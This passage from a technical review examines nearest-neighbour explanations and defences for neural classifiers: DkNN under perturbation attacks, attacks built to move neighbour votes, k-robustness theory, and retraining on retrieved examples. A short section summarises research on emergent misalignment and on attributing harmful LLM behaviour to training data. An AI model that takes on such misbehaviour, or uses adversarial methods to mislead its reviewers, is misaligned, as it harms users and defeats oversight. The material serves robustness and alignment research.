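| RoBERTa with backoff | 79.4 | 80.8 | 54.7 | 71.6 |

BERT gained about 2.8 points on average. If the test pairs are half entailments and half non-entailments, as in the full dataset, its accuracy on entailments must have fallen by about the same amount, from 80.8% before backoff to 77.9% after. Each figure is twice the overall accuracy minus the mean accuracy on non-entailments.

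| BERT's "entailment" answers | Without backoff | With backoff |
|---|---|---|
| On entailments | 80.8% | 77.9% |
| On non-entailments | 76.0% | 73.1% |
| Difference | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |

With backoff, BERT answered "entailment" less often but was no better at telling the two labels apart. A developer could get the same effect without neighbours by requiring a higher probability before accepting "entailment", which would have been a useful control. For RoBERTa, the same calculation shows that backoff improved the difference slightly, from 18.6 to 19.2 points.

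The largest gain was BERT's on the constituent heuristic, where accuracy on non-entailments rose from 18.2% to 24.6%, still leaving three quarters of these pairs wrong. The pairs are divided equally among five templates. The gain of 6.4 points equals about a third of the examples from one template, so it could come from a single type of sentence.

Rajani and colleagues also plotted RoBERTa's vectors for a small sample of the constituent pairs. The vote corrected some errors on non-entailments but slightly worsened the results in much smaller clusters.

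### DkNN against attacks on the network

Perturbation attacks usually limit how much each pixel can change, on a scale from 0 to 1. Papernot and McDaniel used three existing attacks. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) changes the image in one step, while the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes many smaller steps within the same limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) has no fixed limit and searches for a small overall change that makes the network misclassify the image. The table shows accuracy on the attacked images.

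| Dataset | Attack | Pixel limit | Network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW | None | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW | None | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | CW | None | 3.0% | 74.5% |

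DkNN did best against CW, probably because CW searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. The image's vectors may then barely cross the network's decision boundary, and most of their neighbours can still come from the right class. Papernot and McDaniel found that fewer neighbours matched the network's wrong answer for CW than for the other attacks. Against BIM, DkNN got more than 80% of the images wrong on all three datasets.

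They argue that low credibility can flag many of the remaining errors. For the attacked traffic signs, DkNN's credibility was mostly below 0.5, while the network's softmax probability for its wrong answers was often above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. The neighbours in the early layers also had more varied labels for attacked signs than for unattacked ones, which is a useful warning of an attack.

However, these attacks targeted only the network. An attacker who knows about the vote can try to change the neighbours too. Papernot and McDaniel tested one such attack, which altered an image so that its first-layer vector resembled that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of the MNIST images with a pixel limit of 0.3, and on 70.0% of the SVHN images with a limit of 0.1.

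They nevertheless describe DkNN as robust to the attacks of this kind they considered, because the images that fooled it looked ambiguous or like a different digit. If an attacker has turned a 3 into an 8, "8" is the right answer. But they supported this with printed examples and did not measure how often the changes would alter people's answers. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on SVHN, so the claim of robustness there depends heavily on that measurement.

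### Attacks aimed at the neighbours

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the same network design and k of 75. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 98.83%. With a pixel limit of 0.2, Papernot and McDaniel's attack left accuracy at 88.91%, while the new attack reduced it to 17.44%, and to zero with a limit of 0.3. Most of DkNN's apparent robustness was therefore due to the weakness of the earlier attack.

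Credibility provided only partial protection. If DkNN rejected every image with a credibility below 0.1, its accuracy on ordinary images would fall to 91.15%, and 28% of the adversarial images made with a limit of 0.2 would still pass, as would 43% of those made with a limit of 0.3. The attackers had not tried to raise credibility, so an attack that did might get more images through.

In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to imitate the neighbour vote and used it to guide the FGSM and BIM attacks. They tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The table gives DkNN's accuracy before and after they adapted each attack to the vote.

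| Dataset | FGSM | Adapted FGSM | BIM | Adapted BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.90% | 28.08% | 16.80% | 5.97% |
| SVHN | 28.60% | 19.94% | 17.90% | 10.23% |
| FashionMNIST | 31.65% | 24.65% | 16.28% | 12.88% |

The adapted attacks were stronger in every case, although BIM was already so effective that little accuracy was left to remove. Li and colleagues also found that a credibility threshold of 0.5 on MNIST would reject 71.42% of the adversarial images but also 47.54% of the ordinary ones, which is too many for most uses.

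Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, measured how much larger a change is needed to fool DkNN than the network alone, which accuracy under a fixed limit doesn't show. For each model, they took 100 MNIST images it had classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each image, measured by Euclidean length, that made the model misclassify it. Switching two pixels from black to white is a change of length about 1.41, but an attack can spread a change of that length over the whole image.

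Some of their networks had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Mean length, ordinary training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Mean length, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 98.78% | 1.40 | 96.47% | 2.83 |
| DkNN, all layers | 98.77% | 1.75 | 97.73% | 2.46 |
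| Neighbours at the last hidden layer | 99.10% | 1.52 | 98.71% | 2.30 |

Fooling DkNN took image changes about 26% larger than fooling the ordinary network, a real but modest gain. Adversarial training doubled the size of the change needed to fool the network without neighbours. Adding neighbours to the adversarially trained network seems to have lowered its robustness while improving its accuracy on ordinary images.

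Each length is an upper limit on the smallest successful change, because a better search might find a smaller one. The comparison also used different attacks for the networks and the neighbour methods. The 2020 attack succeeded with smaller changes than the 2019 attack against every neighbour method, so apparent robustness again fell as the attacks improved.

Credibility did better here than in the earlier tests. When the search accepted only images whose neighbours all came from the wrong class (a credibility of 1), the mean length rose to 4.03. When it required only about 98% of neighbours to come from that class, the mean length was 3.39 and credibility was at least 0.275. People could clearly see both kinds of change, which contained features of the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore think credibility could be a good filter for MNIST, although they warn that a better attack could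 prove this wrong.

A difference of 2% in the neighbours' labels lowers credibility from 1 to 0.275. With 75 neighbours at each of four layers, that is only six labels out of 300. This sensitivity helps explain why the thresholds above rejected so many ordinary images.

### Moving the vector also moves the neighbours

A neighbour lookup uses only the vectors that the network produces. If an attacker changes a picture of a 6 so that its vector lies among those of 5s, the lookup will return 5s, and the prediction based on them will be wrong for the same reason as the network's own prediction.

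A simple calculation shows how far the vector must move. Suppose that k is 1, the nearest training example of the right class is at distance $a$, and the nearest example of any other class is at distance $b$. If the vector moves by $m$, the right example is at most $a + m$ away, and the wrong one is at least $b - m$ away. The answer therefore can't change as long as

$$m < \frac{b - a}{2}$$

When the lookup compares raw pixels, $m$ is the length of the change to the image. When it compares vectors from a later layer, the network may turn a small change to the image into a large $m$. The attacker benefits by finding a direction that the network stretches much more than it stretches the differences between ordinary images. If the layer stretched all distances equally, the attacker would gain nothing, because $a$ and $b$ would grow too.

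Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 results fit this explanation. When their attack could change each pixel by at most 0.2, a plain kNN classifier on raw pixels kept 85.14% accuracy, compared with 17.44% for DkNN. They suspect that a per-pixel limit doesn't suit an attack on Euclidean distances between pixels, so the gap may overstate the difference in robustness. Their later search found a mean perturbation length of 2.19 for raw pixels with k = 5, still longer than the 1.75 for DkNN on an ordinary network, but the raw-pixel classifier was about two points less accurate on ordinary images.

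A geometric argument also suggests that neighbours among raw inputs are robust. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) summarises Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's claim that, under certain assumptions, perturbation attacks exploit directions perpendicular to the surface on which ordinary data lie. If the surface is flat near the input and the attacker moves the input a distance $t$ perpendicular to it, every squared distance to a training example on the surface grows from $d^2$ to $d^2 + t^2$, so the order of the neighbours stays the same. A network trained only on data from the surface could still respond strongly to this shift, and neighbours among its vectors would then lose this protection.

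Experiments on MNIST give the idea some support. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), changes of up to 0.5 per pixel reduced a robust network's accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbours kept 78%. When the attack targeted nearest neighbours instead, the altered images began to look like digits from the wrong class. However, MNIST images are unusually easy to compare by their pixels. Sitawarin and Wagner note that kNN struggles with most real-world data because of their high dimension, which is the reason for using a network's vectors instead.

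A neighbour vote at the last hidden layer depends heavily on the network, and its mean perturbation length in the 2020 experiments was only 9% longer than the network's. This vote is the closest counterpart to Rajani and colleagues' lookup, which also uses a single late layer. They didn't run perturbation attacks, and text differs from images because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. But an edit that moves BERT's final vector into the wrong class would also tend to give it neighbours from that class.

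The attack can therefore change the explanation as well as the prediction. Sitawarin and Wagner show the five nearest neighbours at each of DkNN's four layers for a picture of a 6. All 20 were 6s before the attack. After the successful attacks, most neighbours were 5s, and at the last layer almost all were. Someone who saw only that layer would find consistent support for the wrong answer. The first layer's neighbours were generally still 6s, so comparing layers could have revealed a problem. Li and colleagues show an MNIST example in which most neighbours at every layer came from the wrong class, so this check can also fail.

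An attacker might also keep the prediction the same and change only which examples appear. In principle this is easier, because the vector can stay within its class and only has to move far enough to reorder the nearby examples. These experiments didn't test this, because each attack aimed to change the predicted class. Someone might use such an attack to hide a shortcut from a reader who inspects the neighbours.

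### How robustness depends on k

A larger k can make a vote harder to change, because the attacker has to replace more neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner tested this with a kNN classifier that separated 3s from 5s by their raw pixels. The changes their attack needed had a mean length of 2.75 at k = 1, 2.97 at k = 3 and 3.09 at k = 5. An exact search at k = 1 found a mean of 2.48, so the attack's figures are somewhat too high.

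Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied how the robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers changes as the training set grows. Their theory covers two classes and Euclidean distance. They define a classifier's robustness radius at an input as the distance to the closest point with a different predicted label. An attacker who can move the input by less than this radius can't change the prediction.

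They prove that if k stays fixed, the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever the correct label is uncertain, assuming the data have a density and label probabilities change smoothly. Suppose 90% of the examples in some region have label A and 10% have label B. In a random group of three, B has a majority about 2.8% of the time. With enough training data, many small groups will lie close to any input, and some will have a B majority. These groups get closer to the input as the data become denser. Raising k to 15 lowers the chance of a B majority to about one in 30,000, but a large enough training set will still contain such groups.

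Accuracy can remain high while this happens. In the same region, a classifier with k = 1 is right when the input and its nearest neighbour have the same label, which has a probability of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore not show that a tiny change to the input could flip almost any of the classifier's answers.

The result is different if k grows quickly enough with the training set. If the vectors have $d$ dimensions and there are $n$ training examples, robustness approaches that of the best possible classifier when k is at least of the order

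$$\sqrt{d\, n \log n}$$

With so many neighbours, the share of each label among them is close to its true probability everywhere at once, so no small region contains a misleading majority. The guaranteed robustness is limited by that of the best possible classifier, which may have a small robustness radius near the boundary between classes.

This k is impractically large. If we ignore the unknown constant, the formula gives about 39,000 for BERT's 768 dimensions and ANLI's 162,865 training pairs. Rajani and colleagues used 64. For the 1,666 original SNLI pairs, the formula gives about 3,100, which is more than the whole training set.

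These figures are only a rough guide, because NLI has three labels and the vectors may vary in far fewer than 768 directions. The formula also gives a sufficient k, but it is not known whether a smaller one would work. The theory measures changes in the vector space where neighbours are looked up, so even a large robustness radius wouldn't help much if a small edit to the text moved the vector a long way.

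The negative result applies only where labels are uncertain. If every example in a region has the same label, an input well inside it can be robust even with a small k. Handwritten digits may nearly meet this condition, but NLI often doesn't, as the disagreements between SNLI's crowdworkers show.

Because such a large k is impractical, they proposed cleaning the training set for a classifier with k = 1. Their method keeps examples whose labels clearly match their neighbours' labels, then removes as few others as possible so that examples with different labels are never close together. On three datasets, it was at least about as robust as ordinary and adversarially trained nearest-neighbour classifiers. The method handles only two classes and does not provide a way to obtain vectors that an attacker can't easily move.

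### Training the network to protect the vote

The next defence changes the network's weights as well as the decision rule. In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) developed an attack on neighbour votes and a training method to resist it. Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

They first attacked DkNN on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. When DkNN used neighbours from two layers, its accuracy was 54.9% under Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack, 54.1% under AdvKNN and 41.0% under the new attack. The new attack also worked without exact knowledge of the defence. When it targeted both layers but DkNN used only the later one, accuracy was 37.1%, almost the same as the 36.7% when it targeted only that layer.

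Images with unanimous neighbours were much harder to attack. Among images whose prediction survived the attack, 86.89% originally had 50 neighbours with the same label, compared with 22.91% of those whose prediction changed. A developer could use neighbour agreement to identify vulnerable predictions, but would miss the successful attacks on images with unanimous neighbours.

The defence adds a term to the adversarial training loss that pulls the vector of an attacked image towards those of training images from its own class and pushes it away from those of other classes. The table compares this with adversarial training alone. DkNN used neighbours from one late layer and was tested against the new attack, while the network alone was tested against a standard attack on its own predictions.

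| Dataset and decision rule | Adversarial training | With the added term | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DkNN | 36.7% | 43.6% | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, network alone | 31.7% | 40.4% | 8.7 |
| Imagenette, DkNN | 26.7% | 30.6% | 3.9 |
| Imagenette, network alone | 19.6% | 29.9% | 10.3 |

The network alone gained more accuracy than DkNN on both datasets, even though its predictions use no neighbours. DkNN's lead fell from 5.0 to 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, and from 7.1 to 0.7 on Imagenette. The two decision rules faced different attacks, so their accuracies aren't strictly comparable. Still, the network's larger gains suggest that the training helped by making the vectors harder for an attack to move, which benefits any rule that uses them.

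## Robustness after retraining on retrieved examples

Rajani and colleagues tested attribution by deleting the pairs that their lookup retrieved most often and retraining BERT. They never retrained a model to make it more robust, and their backoff method leaves the weights unchanged. Evidence on whether retraining on retrieved examples weakens a shortcut has to come from other experiments, most of which choose examples by estimated influence rather than by similarity alone.

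### Four ways to change the training data

A developer who has retrieved training examples can train the model further on them, remove them, correct their labels, or add new examples that contrast with them. Some of these changes can strengthen a shortcut that others weaken. Suppose "not" appears in the hypothesis of 100 training pairs, of which 60 are contradictions, 20 are neutral and 20 are entailments. For a misclassified input, the developer retrieves ten of the 60 contradictions.

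| Change | Pairs with "not" | Share that are contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% |
| Train on the ten a second time | 110 | 64% |
| Remove the ten | 90 | 56% |
| Correct three wrong labels to neutral | 100 | 57% |
| Add ten pairs with "not" and other labels | 110 | 55% |

Further training strengthens the link here because the neighbours of a misclassified input tend to carry the label that the network wrongly predicted. The same result follows from the formula for a single training step. Suppose the correct label is entailment, but the network gives contradiction 0.5, entailment 0.3 and neutral 0.2. Subtracting the correct label from these probabilities gives an error of (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). A close neighbour labelled contradiction, to which the network already assigns that label with probability 0.8, might have an error of (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The dot product of the two errors is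 −0.15, so a training step on this neighbour makes the correct answer less likely.

The examples retrieved for a correct prediction can still be the wrong ones to retrain on. For the HANS pair about the manager and the secretary, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* lists high-overlap training pairs that most support BERT's correct answer, and all of these are entailments. Training further on them could also push BERT towards "entailment" when the shared words are misleading.

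**Removing examples** weakens the link but discards correct data. To reduce the share of contradictions to a third, the developer would have to delete 40 of the 60, and those pairs also teach the model what negation means.

Relabelling helps only if wrong labels cause the problem. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes CINCER, a system that checks new examples whose labels look suspicious. It finds the training examples that are the model's strongest evidence against the label, and a person can then relabel the new example, the training examples or both. *InfFeed* (2024) uses influence functions to select automatically labelled examples for annotators to check. If the labels are already right, as in most of SNLI, changing them to remove a shortcut would add errors to the data.

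**Contrasting examples** keep the original data and make the pattern less predictive. In the example above, it would take 80 new pairs to reach a third. The counterfactual revisions of SNLI show the risk, since they weakened some patterns but strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Results on images are more encouraging. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) trained classifiers on images altered to change a classifier's decision while remaining plausible. One dataset was Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird and only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. Accuracy on the worst group was 12% higher than with standard training. Like HANS for text, this result covers examples where the shortcut fails, but the method doesn't retrieve neighbours.

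### Further training on influential examples

*FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) uses a nearest-neighbour lookup to select candidate training examples, then ranks only those candidates with influence functions. For a BERT model trained on about 390,000 MNLI pairs, with its first nine layers frozen, the full search took more than two hours per input. Limiting the search to 1,000 candidates, estimating the Hessian term faster and using four processors cut this to about a minute and a half.

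The nearest-neighbour lookup misses many influential examples. Guo and colleagues found that the 50,000 nearest neighbours included close to 60% of the most influential examples, compared with about 15% for random selection. The 5,000 nearest included about 20%, compared with 1.5%. Similarity is therefore a much better filter than chance, but a search limited to 1,000 candidates would miss at least four fifths of the most influential examples. In a small test on ten inputs, removing the examples chosen by the fast method still changed the loss about as much as removing those chosen by the full search.

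To correct a model's errors, they repeated the following steps ten times:

1. Draw ten labelled "anchor" examples from a validation set for the weakness in question.
2. Estimate which training examples would lower the loss on the anchors if they had more weight.
3. Take one gradient step on ten of these helpful examples.

The procedure uses the anchors' correct labels, so it selects examples that support the right answer. The neighbours of a misclassified input mostly support the mistake instead. Further training can therefore help here, even though training on those neighbours would probably do harm.

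As controls, Guo and colleagues trained on random examples, harmful examples and the anchors themselves. They didn't report a control using the nearest neighbours without ranking them by influence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from that of influence. The last column below is the difference between two figures they report.

| Test set | Source of the selected examples | Gain in accuracy | Gain from the anchors alone |
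|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | MNLI, already used in training | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| HANS | HANS training set, new to the model | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| ANLI | ANLI training set, new to the model | 2.7% | 1.0% |

These results are averages over three repetitions. Training directly on the anchors, without any retrieval, produced more than half of each gain on HANS. Helpful examples generally did better than random ones, and harmful examples from MNLI lowered accuracy on HANS. This is good evidence that the influence scores carried useful information. When the examples were new to the model, random ones also worked reasonably well, which is unsurprising for HANS because its training and test pairs follow the same kinds of template.

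Guo and colleagues tested on two adversarial test sets, HANS and ANLI, but ran no perturbation attacks. They also took their anchors from the datasets they tested on. For HANS, they set aside 1% of the evaluation pairs, or about 100 for each heuristic. As with the thresholds for backoff, choosing anchors this way requires already knowing the weakness.

Two further results limit the claim. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, the loss fell but accuracy didn't rise, because the probabilities moved toward the correct labels without changing the top answer. On Amazon reviews chosen to differ from the training data, training on either the helpful examples or the anchors had little effect. Guo and colleagues suspect that the anchors didn't represent the test set well.

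### Adding a person's judgement

In *HILDIF*, Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) drew their anchors from MNLI instead and used HANS only for testing. They also had one expert user score the 10 or 20 training examples that the faster influence method returned for each of five anchors. Scores ran from 1 (very different from the anchor) to 5 (very similar), where "similar" meant that both examples contained the same heuristic or artifact. The program then made ten reworded copies of an example for each point of its score, so a score of 3 led to 30 copies. BERT was trained on these copies.

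The experiments compared random anchors with anchors chosen by hand because they contained lexical overlap or a subsequence. In the versions where no person scored the examples, every example got a score of 5. The table shows accuracy on HANS with 20 examples per anchor, averaged here over the three heuristics.

| Anchors | Training data | Entailments | Non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No further training | 99.5% | 2.7% |
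| Random | Influential examples as they are | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| Random | Reworded copies, no scores | 97.7% | 7.8% |
| Random | Reworded copies, scored by a person | 98.0% | 8.5% |
| Chosen by hand | Reworded copies, no scores | 97.8% | 13.4% |
| Chosen by hand | Reworded copies, scored by a person | 94.3% | 27.0% |

The second row shows Zylberajch and colleagues' version of the FastIF procedure, which had almost no effect. They ran one round instead of ten and used fewer anchors, which may explain part of the difference. But the main reason is probably that random MNLI pairs seldom reveal the weakness that HANS tests. The earlier gains on HANS probably depended on using anchors from HANS.

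The full method did more than make BERT answer "entailment" less often. Accuracy on non-entailments rose by about 24 points while accuracy on entailments fell by about 5, so overall accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. BERT with backoff had gained as much on one half of HANS as it lost on the other. A higher threshold for "entailment" might still produce part of the full method's improvement, but that control is missing here too.

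The person's scores may have helped by concentrating the training on relevant examples. They can't have helped by adding data, since a score below 5 reduces the number of copies. With random anchors, the scores made little difference, and Zylberajch and colleagues report that most of those examples were hard to compare because they contained several heuristics or none.

Boosting examples that fit a heuristic can weaken the model's reliance on it only if enough of them have labels that contradict it. If the user had boosted high-overlap entailments, the shortcut should have become stronger. Accuracy on non-entailments was highest for the constituent heuristic, at 41.6%, although the user had not chosen anchors for it. This is some evidence of improvement beyond the targeted patterns, but every constituent pair also has high lexical overlap.

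HILDIF's results average three training runs, and accuracy on MNLI stayed close to its original level. The only user was an expert, and picking the anchors by hand required knowing the shortcut in advance. HILDIF is therefore evidence that people can help repair a known shortcut. The repair was tested on an adversarial test set, not against perturbation attacks.

### Training a network to ignore a known confounder

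In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) changed the network so that a known spurious feature, or confounder, no longer affects which training examples are influential. They built a dataset, TextLen, in which BERT had to tell short sentences from long ones. Each sentence began with the word "Negative" or "Positive". This word matched the length class in 90% of the 1,500 training sentences but only half of the test sentences.

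They measured influence by the cosine between two examples' gradients. For a training sentence used as a probe, they compared two groups of sentences from the same class. Group A started with the same word as the probe, and group B started with the other word. A model that used only length should find both groups about equally influential, but for a typical probe in the ordinary model, the averages differed by 0.15. Influence tuning adds a loss that penalises this difference:

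$$J = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in A} I(x^i, x') - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in B} I(x^i, x')\right)^2$$

where $x'$ is the probe, $I$ is the influence score and $m$ is the number of examples drawn from each group. For TextLen, training alternated between 50 ordinary steps and a round of steps that reduced $J$. Averaged over 40 probes, the final difference in influence was 0.093 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.035 after influence tuning and 0.019 for a model trained without the added words.

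A faster variant, embedding tuning, replaces influence with the similarity of BERT's last-layer vectors. The two are equal when influence is computed from only the last-layer weights for the label that the two examples share. Their prediction errors for that label have the same sign, so they cancel in the cosine between gradients, leaving $\cos(h, h')$. Embedding tuning therefore moves the vectors until a probe is about as similar to same-class examples with the other confounder value as to same-class examples with its own.

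In the second dataset, MSGS, the task was to decide whether a sentence's main verb ended in "-ing". The relative position of "the" and "a" also predicted the answer in 99.7% of the 5,000 training sentences, but in 66.7% of the test sentences. The baseline was adversarial training, which here means training the network to predict the label while making the confounder hard to recover from its vectors. This is different from the adversarial training used to defend against perturbation attacks.

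| Training method | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Confounder removed from the data | 85.0% | Not tested |

Both new methods did significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning across five random seeds. On TextLen, embedding tuning recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the confounder. This is good evidence that the pattern of similarities between the vectors affects the shortcut, and that changing this pattern can make a model more accurate where the shortcut fails.

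Han and Tsvetkov chose the groups by their confounder labels, so their result is not evidence for retraining on retrieved neighbours. They also tried labelling only part of the training set, and write that both methods still beat the baselines with only 5% to 20% of the examples labelled. Their MSGS results don't fully support this, because four of the six accuracies with 5%, 10% or 20% labelled were below the 83.4% for adversarial training. The averages also leave out some runs that failed to fit the training data.

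After embedding tuning, the confounder should be less visible in the retrieved examples because training directly rewarded that outcome. The neighbours are therefore no longer independent evidence that the shortcut has gone, and a separate test of accuracy is needed. Han and Tsvetkov used test sets that weaken the link between the confounder and the label, but they did not test perturbation attacks.

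### Removing the data behind unwanted behaviour in language models

Recent work on large language models has mostly tried to remove harmful behaviour rather than shortcuts in classification. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Concept Influence* (2026) scored training examples by how much they contributed to such behaviour, then retrained models on different selections. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting, while training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixed dataset.

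Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, also strengthened or weakened emergent misalignment by filtering data and retraining. Attribution scores worked best for the model used to compute them, which suggests they capture something specific to that model. But a harmfulness score computed without access to the model's internals could also identify consequential examples, so attribution is not always necessary when the harmful content is visible in the text.

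Jiao and colleagues compared a gradient-based attribution method with WildGuard, a safety classifier, by removing the 30 examples that each ranked as most unsafe and then retraining the model. In what they call the homogeneous setting, the attribution method improved safety more.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses a model's activations to trace behaviour to training data, then compares removing that data with relabelling it. The model, OLMo 2, was trained on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, and some of these pairs had taught it a harmful form of compliance that nobody had planted. Removing the identified pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, while switching which answer was preferred reduced it by 78%. Removing the data supplied by problematic models reduced it by 85%. Switching labels modestly reduced capability at larger scale, while filtering did not reduce it in the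 tests.

Switching may work better because it turns each harmful pair into a contrasting example. This makes sense when the preferred answer was the wrong one, but it would not work for most SNLI contradictions that mention colours, because their labels are correct.

Similarity methods can also miss the relevant data. *Concept Influence* includes methods that project a model's activations onto a direction associated with a trait, and these outperformed influence functions when the harmful training data resembled the evaluation questions. But when the harmful data came from a distant subject, such as GSM8K's maths problems, simple filtering by direction sometimes failed entirely.

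All these results measure how often or how strongly a model shows an unwanted behaviour. None comes from adversarial test sets like HANS or from perturbation attacks. Shortcuts are also likely to be harder to remove this way, because each training example that teaches one may be harmless and correctly labelled, and the problem is only how often the pattern and the label occur together.

### Training on the neighbours of each input

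Test-time training on nearest neighbours is the most literal form of retraining on retrieved examples. The model trains briefly on an input's neighbours before it answers, then returns to its original weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) traces the idea to locally weighted regression in the 1970s and explains that the adapted weights need to work only for the current input, rather than for every possible input. Even a linear model can fit a highly nonlinear pattern this way.

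Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, retrained language models on examples retrieved from the Pile, a collection of texts from 22 sources. They stored vectors for 210 million training sequences and retrieved up to 50 neighbours for each test text. The model took one gradient step on each neighbour, starting with the closest, with extra steps for long texts. Starting with the furthest neighbour worked significantly worse. The vectors came from a separate RoBERTa model, so the neighbours don't show what the language model treats as similar.

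Hardt and Sun measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Retraining on 50 neighbours reduced it by about 20% overall and by more than 60% for some models on computer code, and the first 20 neighbours gave most of the gain. About 4% of a sample of validation texts had a near-exact match in the index. The test text also served as the search query, so the gain might have come partly from searching with the words that the model then had to predict. When they searched with the first half of each text and tested on the second, the results hardly changed.

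*Reproducibility Report* (2025) supports the main result. Training loss fell overall as the number of neighbours grew, though it fluctuated for books and scientific papers, perhaps because some neighbours were less relevant. According to *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, later work improved the choice of neighbours and extended the method to reasoning tasks with reinforcement learning and to visual-motor tasks.

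Predicting ordinary text better is different from being robust to adversarial test sets or perturbation attacks. The method could easily make a classifier that relies on a shortcut less robust. In the colour example, all four neighbours of the misclassified pair were contradictions, so training on them would make BERT more confident in its mistake. An attacker who had moved the input's vector into the wrong class would also control which examples the model trained on. These are predictions based on how the method works, and a small experiment on HANS could test them.

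### A comparison that would isolate retrieval

The missing experiment would start from one fine-tuned model and compare selection methods using the same number of examples and gradient steps for each, such as 100 examples and ten steps. One copy of the model would train on the nearest neighbours of misclassified validation inputs, another on the examples that influence functions rank highest, and two controls on random examples and high-loss examples respectively. Every training set needs the same mix of labels, since a few extra non-entailment examples could change how often the model answers "entailment", regardless of their other content.

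High-loss examples are an important control because they often contradict the shortcut and can be found without retrieval. The loss must be measured early in training, because Kumar (2026) reports in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that once a network has fitted its training data, loss no longer distinguishes examples that follow a shortcut from those that don't. He instead applies a fixed change to every training input and checks which predictions flip. Predictions flip far more often on examples that don't follow the shortcut. Using these examples to rebalance training raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. This method would be a strong additional control, and it needs only two passes through the network per training example.

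The validation inputs used to guide selection should come from ordinary data such as MNLI, with HANS and ANLI kept for the final test. Zylberajch and colleagues chose their anchors this way but Guo and colleagues did not, which may be why their results differ so much. HANS scores should be reported separately for each label and each template. Detecting gains of a few points would take more than three random seeds.

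If retraining on neighbours worked no better than retraining on high-loss examples, the benefit would come from training on difficult cases, and the lookup would add nothing. If it worked worse than retraining on random examples, this would confirm that training on neighbours reinforces the shortcut they share. A developer should then use the neighbours to decide which contrasting examples to write, and leave them out of further training.
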